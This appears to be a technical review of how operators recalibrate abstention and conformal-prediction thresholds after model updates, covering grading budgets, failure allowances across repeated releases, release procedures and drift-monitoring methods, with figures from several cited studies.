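*Seeing the Options* (Li, 2026) studies a model that chooses which part of a screen to click, or reports that none fits. Within one training run, the share of steps with no fitting option that the model correctly declined varied between 27% and 94%, while its ranking accuracy stayed between 90% and 93%. Most of the training objective depends on differences between the candidates' scores, so all the scores can rise or fall together with little penalty and cross a fixed threshold. A quantile threshold made different versions of the model comparable.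 But because it fixes how often the system abstains, it can't adapt when unanswerable cases become more common.

Security teams face a similar problem each time they retrain a detector. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) gives each release its own conversion from raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.5 always flags one in 1,000 harmless cases. In a test on card payments, the actual rate was 0.1005%, against a target of 0.1%. The test used a single detector, not a series of updates, and the method needs cases known to be harmless, which is already a form of grading. Berlin points out that a detector that had stopped catching attacks would still fit the scale, so teams have to check detection separately.

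Confident mistakes on unfamiliar data are the hardest to catch this way. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects anomalies in computer logs, using data from a logging system kept out of training. The model confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and raised 84 confident false alarms. A temperature fitted on other sources removed nearly all of the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses.

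### Carrying grades over through ungraded pairs

Doula's own method is for a change of input, such as replacing a radar sensor with a camera. The operator has graded radar images, a classifier for camera images, and ungraded pairs that show the same place through both sensors. The method has four steps:

1. Use the pairs to train a converter that turns radar images into camera images.
2. Convert the graded radar images, keep their labels, and have the camera classifier score them.
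3. Compare the classifier's uncertainty (one minus its top probability) on converted and real camera images. Let δ be the largest amount by which the share of converted images below any uncertainty level exceeds the share of real ones, plus a margin for sampling error.
4. Set the cutoff with a stricter miss allowance, α − δ instead of α.

If the allowed miss rate α is 10% and the margin δ is 3 points, the operator calibrates for a 7% miss rate. Getting the margin that small takes a lot of data. At 95% confidence, 1,000 ungraded images of each kind give a margin of 9.4 points, which is nearly the whole 10% allowance, and 10,000 of each give 3.0 points.

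The guarantee assumes that the gap in true-answer scores is at most the gap in uncertainty plus a slack, ε. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε, provided δ is no larger than α. Nobody can measure ε without graded answers. Models A and B, for example, have identical confidence scores, so there is no gap in uncertainty between them, and ε has to account for the whole difference in accuracy.

Doula tested the method on artificially damaged photographs and on satellite images. In 11 of 328 configurations, conversion alone left coverage more than one percentage point below what graded target images would have given. The stricter allowance restored coverage in all 11, where it averaged 97.8%, but made the sets 1.82 times as large. Between radar and colour images, δ was 32 points, far more than the allowance, so the method fell back on the largest calibration score. Coverage was 99%, with 2.5 categories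 per set instead of the 1.02 needed with graded images.

These tests kept the classifier fixed and changed its inputs. None involved a language-model update, which changes the model and may leave the questions unchanged. An untested extension would pair the old and new models' scores on the same question and learn to convert one into the other. This would mainly help an operator who had kept the old scores but deleted the questions, since otherwise the new model could score the graded questions again. It also wouldn't carry over grades of free-form answers, because Doula assumes that both members of a pair have the same label.

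### Estimating lost coverage with optimal transport

A model that scores every option gives some information about the true answer's score, even if nobody knows which option is true. At a given cutoff, a set with every option contains the true answer, and an empty set doesn't. If 15% of sets are full and 98% have at least one option, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true answer) is between 15% and 98%.

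Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, apply this idea to all cutoffs at once:

1. Take the lowest and the highest nonconformity score for each ungraded case. The distribution of the true answers' scores has to lie between the distributions of these two.
2. Use both distributions to compute an upper limit on the coverage gap, averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%.
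3. Adjust the weights of the graded calibration cases until this limit is as small as possible.
4. Set the cutoff from the weighted scores.

One version of the limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. Another replaces the extremes with a randomly chosen option and an option drawn from the model's own probabilities. The resulting two distributions are closer together than the extremes, but the true distribution doesn't always fall between them.

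Using 300 graded and 300 ungraded images, Correia and Louizos obtained these results at a 90% target:

| Images | Coverage, old cutoff | Coverage, lowest and highest scores | Coverage, random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Slightly damaged photographs | 78.7% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Severely damaged photographs | 29.8% | 74.7% | 84.0% |

The improvement is large, but the method does not guarantee 90% coverage. Correia and Louizos say their bound for a single target, the kind an operator needs, is too loose to be of much practical use. They also advise checking for a shift first, because the old cutoff may be better if little has changed. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) describes an earlier method that also reduced coverage losses in practice, but its proof covers only one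 model of how data shift.

Correia and Louizos also kept the model fixed. Their limit depends only on score distributions, so it could mathematically be applied to the old model's scores and the new model's, but this extension is also untested. Reweighting can only select among the old scores, so if an update pushes many true answers' scores above the highest old one, no set of weights can restore coverage.

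### What caution costs

An operator who can't yet trust a new threshold has three fallbacks. The figures below are for a system that used to answer 600 of 1,000 questions with a 10% risk budget.

| Fallback | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model in service | Users wait for the new model's improvements | The old guarantee, if the questions and settings haven't changed |
| Let the new model answer at most 100 questions | At least 500 answers | Wrong answers are at most 10% of all questions, with no limit on selective risk |
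| Grade a random sample of the new model's answers | Graders' time and a short delay | A Clopper–Pearson limit on selective risk |

Keeping the old model is usually the easiest option, but it isn't possible if the provider has retired that model, and it doesn't help if the operator updated the model to handle a new field. Using the strictest threshold from a list of known serving configurations offers no protection, because the new model isn't on the list.

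Abstaining more widely guarantees little for the number of questions it leaves unanswered. The limit in the table holds only because a system that answers 100 questions can't be wrong more than 100 times. In practice, a stricter threshold will usually reduce errors, but the operator can't know by how much.

A few grades can correct a badly wrong threshold. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested a decision model as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, ten graded items per benchmark recovered most of the performance lost to a poorly placed threshold, while a correction without grades didn't help. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe that judges whether a video model has enough evidence to answer. On new data, the old threshold let through 99.28% of cases. Adjusting the threshold with eight graded videos fixed this, but lowered accuracy where the old threshold was already nearly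 right.

Samples this small are not enough to verify a 10% limit at a failure allowance of 5%, which takes at least 29 graded answers with no errors. With 100 graded answers, the threshold passes if at most 4 are wrong. A system with a true selective risk of 5% would pass only 44% of the time. With 200 graded answers and up to 12 errors allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time.

Quantile matching can make this grading more efficient because it gives the operator a single threshold before anyone has seen the grades. The operator can then test that threshold at the full failure allowance instead of dividing the allowance among many candidates. Graders need to grade only a random sample of the answers that pass the threshold, and the old model can stay in service while they work.

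## How should recalibration be run as a routine?

An operator who grades a sample of a new model's answers before switching to it has already done most of the work of recalibrating. To make recalibration routine, the operator also needs a rule for when to repeat it and a failure allowance that covers all the repetitions.

### At each release, on a schedule or continuously

The simplest rule is to recalibrate at every release, meaning every change to the model, its serving settings, its prompt or the documents it retrieves. The operator knows the release date in advance, so no new model has to run with an old threshold. The rule fails when a provider changes a hosted model without notice, or when users start asking different questions.

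Recalibrating on a schedule catches those changes late. If an operator recalibrates every 30 days and an unannounced update is equally likely to arrive on any of them, the old threshold stays in use for 15 days on average. Weekly recalibration cuts this to three and a half days, but takes more than four times as many graded answers. Most of that grading would be unnecessary if the model changed as rarely as the hosted endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. To reduce grading, the operator can send the model a fixed set of questions on the schedule, compare its confidence scores with stored ones, and recalibrate only if the difference is larger than normal variation between runs. This check can't detect a change in what users ask, so the operator should still grade some recent answers.

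Continuous methods adjust or check the threshold after every graded answer. They need a steady supply of grades, and their guarantees are weaker than a release test's. They are more useful as a supplement between releases than as a replacement for recalibrating at each release.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured the effect of recalibrating when a new model is released. In a simulated question-answering service, they replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The service returns prediction sets, at most 10% of which should miss the true answer. The miss rate was 8.9% when they calibrated the new model on fresh questions, but 15.4% when they used the old model's scores instead.

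### Rolling windows that span an update

An operator may keep a rolling window of, say, the last 1,000 graded questions and recompute the threshold from it. After an update, this window mixes answers from the old and new models.

Suppose the sharpening update from the earlier 1,000-question example arrived 200 questions ago. Of the 800 older questions in the window, the old model answered 480 at the 0.80 threshold and got 38 wrong. Of the 200 newer ones, the new model answered 170 and got 24 wrong. The new model's error rate at this threshold is therefore 14.1%, which exceeds a 10% budget. The rate across the whole window is still within budget, at 9.5% (62 errors in 650 answers), because it includes the old model's answers. The last of the old model's answers will leave the window only after another 800 graded questions.

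The operator has to re-score the older questions with the new model or drop them. Re-scoring is possible only if the log contains the questions, the reference answers and everything else the model saw, such as retrieved documents. If it contains only scores and grades, the operator has to drop the 800 older entries and work with the remaining 200.

Logged cases can also be a skewed sample of what users ask. *ConformalGuard* calibrates a phishing filter on emails known to be legitimate. The filter had cleared some of these automatically, analysts had reviewed others, and customers had confirmed the rest. Each route favours different kinds of email. The paper's remedy is to sample so that features such as full email headers are as common in the calibration set as in incoming mail. Users of an abstaining system can rate only the answers they see, a limit that Lee, Jung and Park (2025) address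 in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. The operator therefore has to sample and grade withheld answers to learn whether a lower threshold would be safe.

### A release procedure

*ConformalGuard* recommends a fixed order after any change to the scoring model: freeze the new version, collect fresh calibration data, score them, recompute the threshold, and only then deploy. Dubey and Huo use the same order. For an abstention threshold, the procedure could look like this:

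1. Choose the new version using other questions, then fix it. For a hosted model, use a pinned version name.
2. Record the full configuration: the weights and any adapter, the precision, the temperature, the prompts, the retrieval documents and the method that computes the confidence score. If a model does the grading, record its version too. Store this record with the threshold.
3. Run the fixed version on calibration questions that stayed out of training. These can be new, or the operator can use calibration replay.
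4. Grade every answer whose confidence is above the loosest threshold under consideration.
5. For each task, look for a threshold that passes the Clopper–Pearson test, and note how many questions the system would answer with it.
6. Release the version if every task meets limits on risk and participation that the operator set beforehand. Otherwise, keep the old version and its old threshold.

The record in step 2 matters most when something goes wrong and you need to restore the earlier configuration. The whole configuration has to be restored, because the old model with the new prompt is a third configuration that nobody has calibrated.

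Checking each task separately can reverse the decision. Suppose two thirds of the questions are about billing and one third are legal, and a new version raises overall participation from 65% to 70% within the risk budget. Participation could have risen from 70% to 90% on billing questions but fallen from 55% to 30% on legal ones. The earlier test of Gemma at 4-bit precision suggests that an accuracy check might miss such a fall.

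If no threshold passes, Dubey and Huo allow a team to draw new calibration questions and try again, but they count every attempt, including discarded ones, against the same failure allowance.

Participation can also jump at a release because the confidence scores take only a few values. *ConformalGuard* asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing and got only 10 different numbers across the whole collection. One cutoff caught 56.4% of the unwanted emails, with false alarms on 0.1% of legitimate ones. A looser cutoff caught 88.7%, but its false-alarm rate of 1.5% exceeded the 1% limit. With randomness turned on, averaging three runs instead of using one increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. The filter then caught 73.2% of the unwanted emails instead of 28.5%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% in both cases.

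The evidence for these recommended procedures comes from experiments, not from records of services in operation. *ConformalGuard* used public email collections, and Dubey and Huo used simulations and stored model scores. Providers do document their version names and retirement dates, which a customer can use to schedule a release before the old version becomes unavailable.

### How many graded answers does one reset take?

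Only questions that the system answers count toward the minimum of 29 error-free answers for a 10% risk budget and a 5% failure allowance. If the system answers 60% of questions, the operator needs about 49 questions to reach that minimum.

This minimum is enough only for a model that is almost never wrong above the threshold. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* proposes 50 to 100 human checks for each system and task, in which a person marks the system's most common answer to a question right or wrong. The paper uses these checks for a guarantee that holds on average. Under the stricter Clopper–Pearson rule, a system can make at most one error in 50 checks, and one with a true selective risk of 5% would pass only 28% of the time. At 20 seconds each, 200 checks take little more than an hour, but a legal or medical answer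 can take far longer to verify.

The minimum grows when one failure allowance has to cover several groups of questions. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples, because even a perfect record on so few would not pass. But they also divide the 5% allowance among the groups. With the five overlapping groups they used for ARC, each gets 1%, and the minimum rises to 44 answers without an error. A group of 30 to 43 examples would therefore use up part of the allowance even though it could never pass.

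For prediction sets, the usual calculation always returns a cutoff, but the coverage it gives varies. With 200 questions and a 90% target, the Beta distribution given earlier puts the standard deviation of coverage at 2.1 points, and about one reset in twelve gives coverage below 87%. An operator who recalibrates monthly on fresh questions should therefore expect about one such month a year, even if nothing goes wrong.

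### Twelve releases in a year

A failure allowance of 5% applies to one recalibration. If an operator runs twelve independent ones, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its risk budget is up to

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If the operator reuses the same questions, the results are no longer independent, and the only general upper limit on the chance of at least one failure is 12 × 5%, or 60%. Dubey and Huo put that chance at 99.4% for 100 independent recalibrations.

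Dividing a single 5% allowance among the twelve releases, as suggested earlier, leaves about 0.42% for each. If the number of releases is unknown, Dubey and Huo suggest giving the r-th release 6δ/(π²r²), where δ is the total allowance. These shares shrink with each release, and their sum never exceeds δ.

The table compares the plans at the twelfth release, with one preset threshold and a 10% risk budget. The column for passing assumes 200 graded answers and a true selective risk of 5%.

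| Plan | Allowance at release 12 | Answers needed if none is wrong | Errors allowed in 200 answers | Chance of passing | Chance that any of the 12 thresholds exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every release | 5% | 29 | 12 | 80% | Up to 46%, if independent |
| Equal shares of 5% | 0.42% | 53 | 9 | 45% | At most 5% |
| Shrinking shares of 5% | 0.02% | 81 | 6 | 12% | At most 5% |

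With equal shares, the operator would need about 360 graded answers instead of 200 to bring the chance of passing back to 80%. If each task has its own threshold, eight tasks and twelve releases make 96 thresholds to cover, and each needs at least 72 answers without an error.

Some operators need less protection than this. If each release has at most a 5% chance of a threshold that exceeds its budget, the expected number over twelve releases is at most 0.6, and each such threshold is replaced at the next release. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant, but for a system that gives medical answers, assurance that no threshold exceeds its budget all year may be worth the extra grading.

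### Accepting only updates that bring a gain

Every release uses graded answers and part of the failure allowance, so an operator benefits from skipping updates that improve nothing. Saeed and colleagues' system, SHIFT-JEV, published in October 2026, checks whether each update is worth accepting. For each new batch of training data, they held out 260 questions. They used 80 to decide whether to accept the update and a separate 160 to set a new threshold. The other 20 went into a check on older data.

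Halfway through training, the system compares the half-trained model with the current one on the 80 questions. If it has detected no change in the data and the half-trained model wins no more questions than it loses, it stops training. Otherwise, it finishes training and tests both the half-trained and fully trained versions. It accepts a version only if a sign test on the wins and losses gives a p-value below 0.10 and accuracy on stored older examples falls by at most 5 points. If neither version passes, the system goes back to the previous model.

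In one stage, the new batch was more of the original data, so there was nothing to gain from updating. The check rejected that update in all six runs, three for each model, and accepted the updates for banking requests and general customer requests in all six. An earlier version of the check tested whether the current model was doing worse than before. That version never adapted the smaller model to the customer requests, because accuracy on them hadn't fallen, although training could raise it by 17 to 26 points.

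The newer check was too strict for the larger model. It rejected the update for financial tweets in all three runs, although accuracy on the held-out questions had risen by 2.5 to 7.5 points. With 80 questions, a gain of 5 points might mean 8 wins and 4 losses, which gives a p-value of 0.19. If updates won 10% of questions and lost 5%, the check would need roughly 270 questions to accept them 80% of the time. The larger model ended 0.4 to 1.4 points behind models trained with simpler methods that accepted every update. The smaller model ended 2.4 points ahead of the best of those models, but much of that advantage came from the training method, since removing the check lowered its score by only 1.2 points.

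In separate tests before these updates, Saeed and colleagues measured abstention on nine kinds of changed question, with three training runs for each model. With a 10% risk budget, the full system exceeded the budget in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger one. A system that answered whenever a conformal prediction set had exactly one member went over budget in 14 and 9 tests, respectively. Calibrating on two kinds of data and always using the stricter threshold cut the counts to 3 and 2, but the larger model then answered 52.7% of the changed questions instead of 60.1%. With a 5% budget, the full system stayed within budget in every test, but only because it answered almost nothing.

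After the updates, Saeed and colleagues set each threshold using 160 questions, and they call these thresholds fragile. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered about 5 of 400 questions and got 2 wrong. With their failure allowance of 10%, a threshold can pass on as few as 22 answers if all of them are correct.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Between releases, an operator can let the grades move the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a one-line rule for prediction sets. The procedure keeps a working level, which is the share of misses it aims for when it reads the cutoff from the calibration scores. After each graded case, it updates the level:

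α_next = α_now + γ(α_target − error).

The error is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. If misses occur at the target rate, nine hits cancel out each miss and the level has no net change.

If an update raises the miss rate to 30%, the level falls by an average of 0.005 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.001 per graded answer. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, moving the level from 0.10 to 0.05 would take 50 graded answers. That would take a few hours for a service that grades 500 answers a day, but five days for one that grades 10. In practice it would take longer, because the level falls more slowly as the miss rate approaches the target.

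The rule does limit the number of extra misses. The level can't fall below −0.005, because any level below zero puts every option in the set, which rules out a miss. Adding up the steps shows that a level starting at 0.10 allows at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses more than the target rate would produce. But if the level had drifted up to 0.50 before the update because the model was accurate, the limit would be 101.

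A larger step adapts faster but overcorrects for chance misses. With γ = 0.05, three misses close together would push the level from 0.10 to below zero, and the next set would contain every option. Gibbs and Candès tested the smaller step on the daily volatility of twelve stocks. Coverage stayed close to 90% for all twelve, including four for which a fixed level clearly failed.

Their guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. After T cases, a procedure that starts at 0.10 has a miss rate within 181/T of the target. That margin is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The procedure can miss far too often for a while and make up for it later with needlessly large sets.

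To use the rule for abstention, an operator could count a wrong answer as an error and an abstention as no error. This would control wrong answers as a share of all questions, not selective risk. The operator would also still need resets. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly re-estimating the scores from recent data. If an update pushes more than a tenth of the true answers above every old calibration score, the rule can reach its 10% target only by alternating between the highest old cutoff and sets that contain every possible answer.

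### Restarting calibration when results drift

Long-run average coverage can match its target exactly even when every prediction is useless. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give the example of a procedure that randomly returns an empty set 10% of the time and a set containing every possible answer otherwise, which gives exactly 90% coverage. They therefore measure the gap between coverage and the target at each moment and add up these gaps.

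Their method, DriftOCP, keeps the cutoff fixed for a while and restarts calibration when there are too many or too few misses. After each graded case, it looks back over every recent stretch of n cases under the current cutoff and computes

|misses − α × n| / √n.

If this quantity exceeds a limit for any stretch, the method discards the old scores and starts again. The experiments used a limit of 4. If misses jump from 10% to 30%, the quantity's expected value after n cases is 0.2√n, which takes 400 cases to reach 4. Chance variation will often trigger detection sooner. A limit of 4 is very cautious here, since the quantity's standard deviation is only 0.3 when misses are at 10%. With a limit of 1.5, the same jump would take about 56 cases to detect.

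After a restart, the method keeps the old cutoff for 3 cases, then uses those 3 scores to set a new one. It applies that cutoff to the next 9 cases, uses those 9 scores to set another, and continues with batches that triple in size. It takes 120 graded cases to reach a cutoff based on 81 scores. An operator who knows the release date can avoid both this delay and the delay in detecting the change by calibrating on a prepared set of questions before the release, and use detection only for unannounced changes.

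Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference on simulated data, using a random-forest model that stayed fixed while the data changed. Large steps made the adaptive rule's cutoff unstable when nothing was changing, and small steps made it slow to adjust after a sudden change. In every setting, DriftOCP did about as well as the adaptive rule did with the best step size for that setting, which an operator can't know beforehand.

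A second experiment tested a linear regression with ten inputs that was updated after each of 10,000 observations, while the distribution of the inputs changed abruptly twice. A variant of the method kept coverage near 90%, apart from a slight bias at the start, and gave narrower prediction intervals than a version with a fixed model. This setting is very different from a language-model release, which replaces the model all at once instead of changing it a little at each step. The variant's guarantee also assumes stable training, in which a single example has little effect on the fitted model, and Liang and colleagues say this can be hard to verify in deep learning.

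### An alarm that runs across releases

An operator may prefer to leave the threshold alone between releases and receive a warning if it stops working. Checking the error rate every day with an ordinary statistical test would eventually produce a false alarm, because each check is another chance of a misleading result. Dubey and Huo avoid this with a running bet. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each graded question, stakes part of it on a miss. If b is the highest miss rate allowed and λ is the stake, the wealth is multiplied by

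1 + λ(1 − b) after a miss, and by 1 − λb otherwise.

With b = 0.10 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a hit multiplies it by 0.8. At a miss rate of 10%, these factors average 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the operator checks. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the wealth typically reaches 40 after about 25 graded questions.

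The bet's value carries over from one release to the next instead of resetting to 1, because each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. The total probability of a false alarm is then at most 2.5% plus the combined failure allowance for all recalibrations.

b has to be higher than the target because the operator doesn't know a new cutoff's exact miss rate. When Dubey and Huo calibrated on 100 questions with a 10% target and an allowance of 1.25%, the limit they could guarantee was 17.5%. With 200 questions it would be about 15%, and with 1,000 about 12%. A larger calibration set allows a lower b, which makes the alarm more sensitive. With a well-chosen stake, detecting a jump in the miss rate to 30% takes about 80 graded questions at b = 0.175, compared with about 25 at b = 0.10.

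Dubey and Huo tested the alarm on stored Qwen2.5-1.5B scores for MMLU-Pro. After 500 questions from a mix of subjects, they switched to a single subject. A separate check identified the harmful switches, which pushed misses over the limit. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 cases with a harmless switch or no switch. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, it detected rises in misses to 14.6% or more within 5,000 questions about 99% of the time, but a rise to 12.3% only 60% of the time. A service that grades 20 answers a day would take more than eight months to collect 5,000, so a small excess could easily last until the next release.
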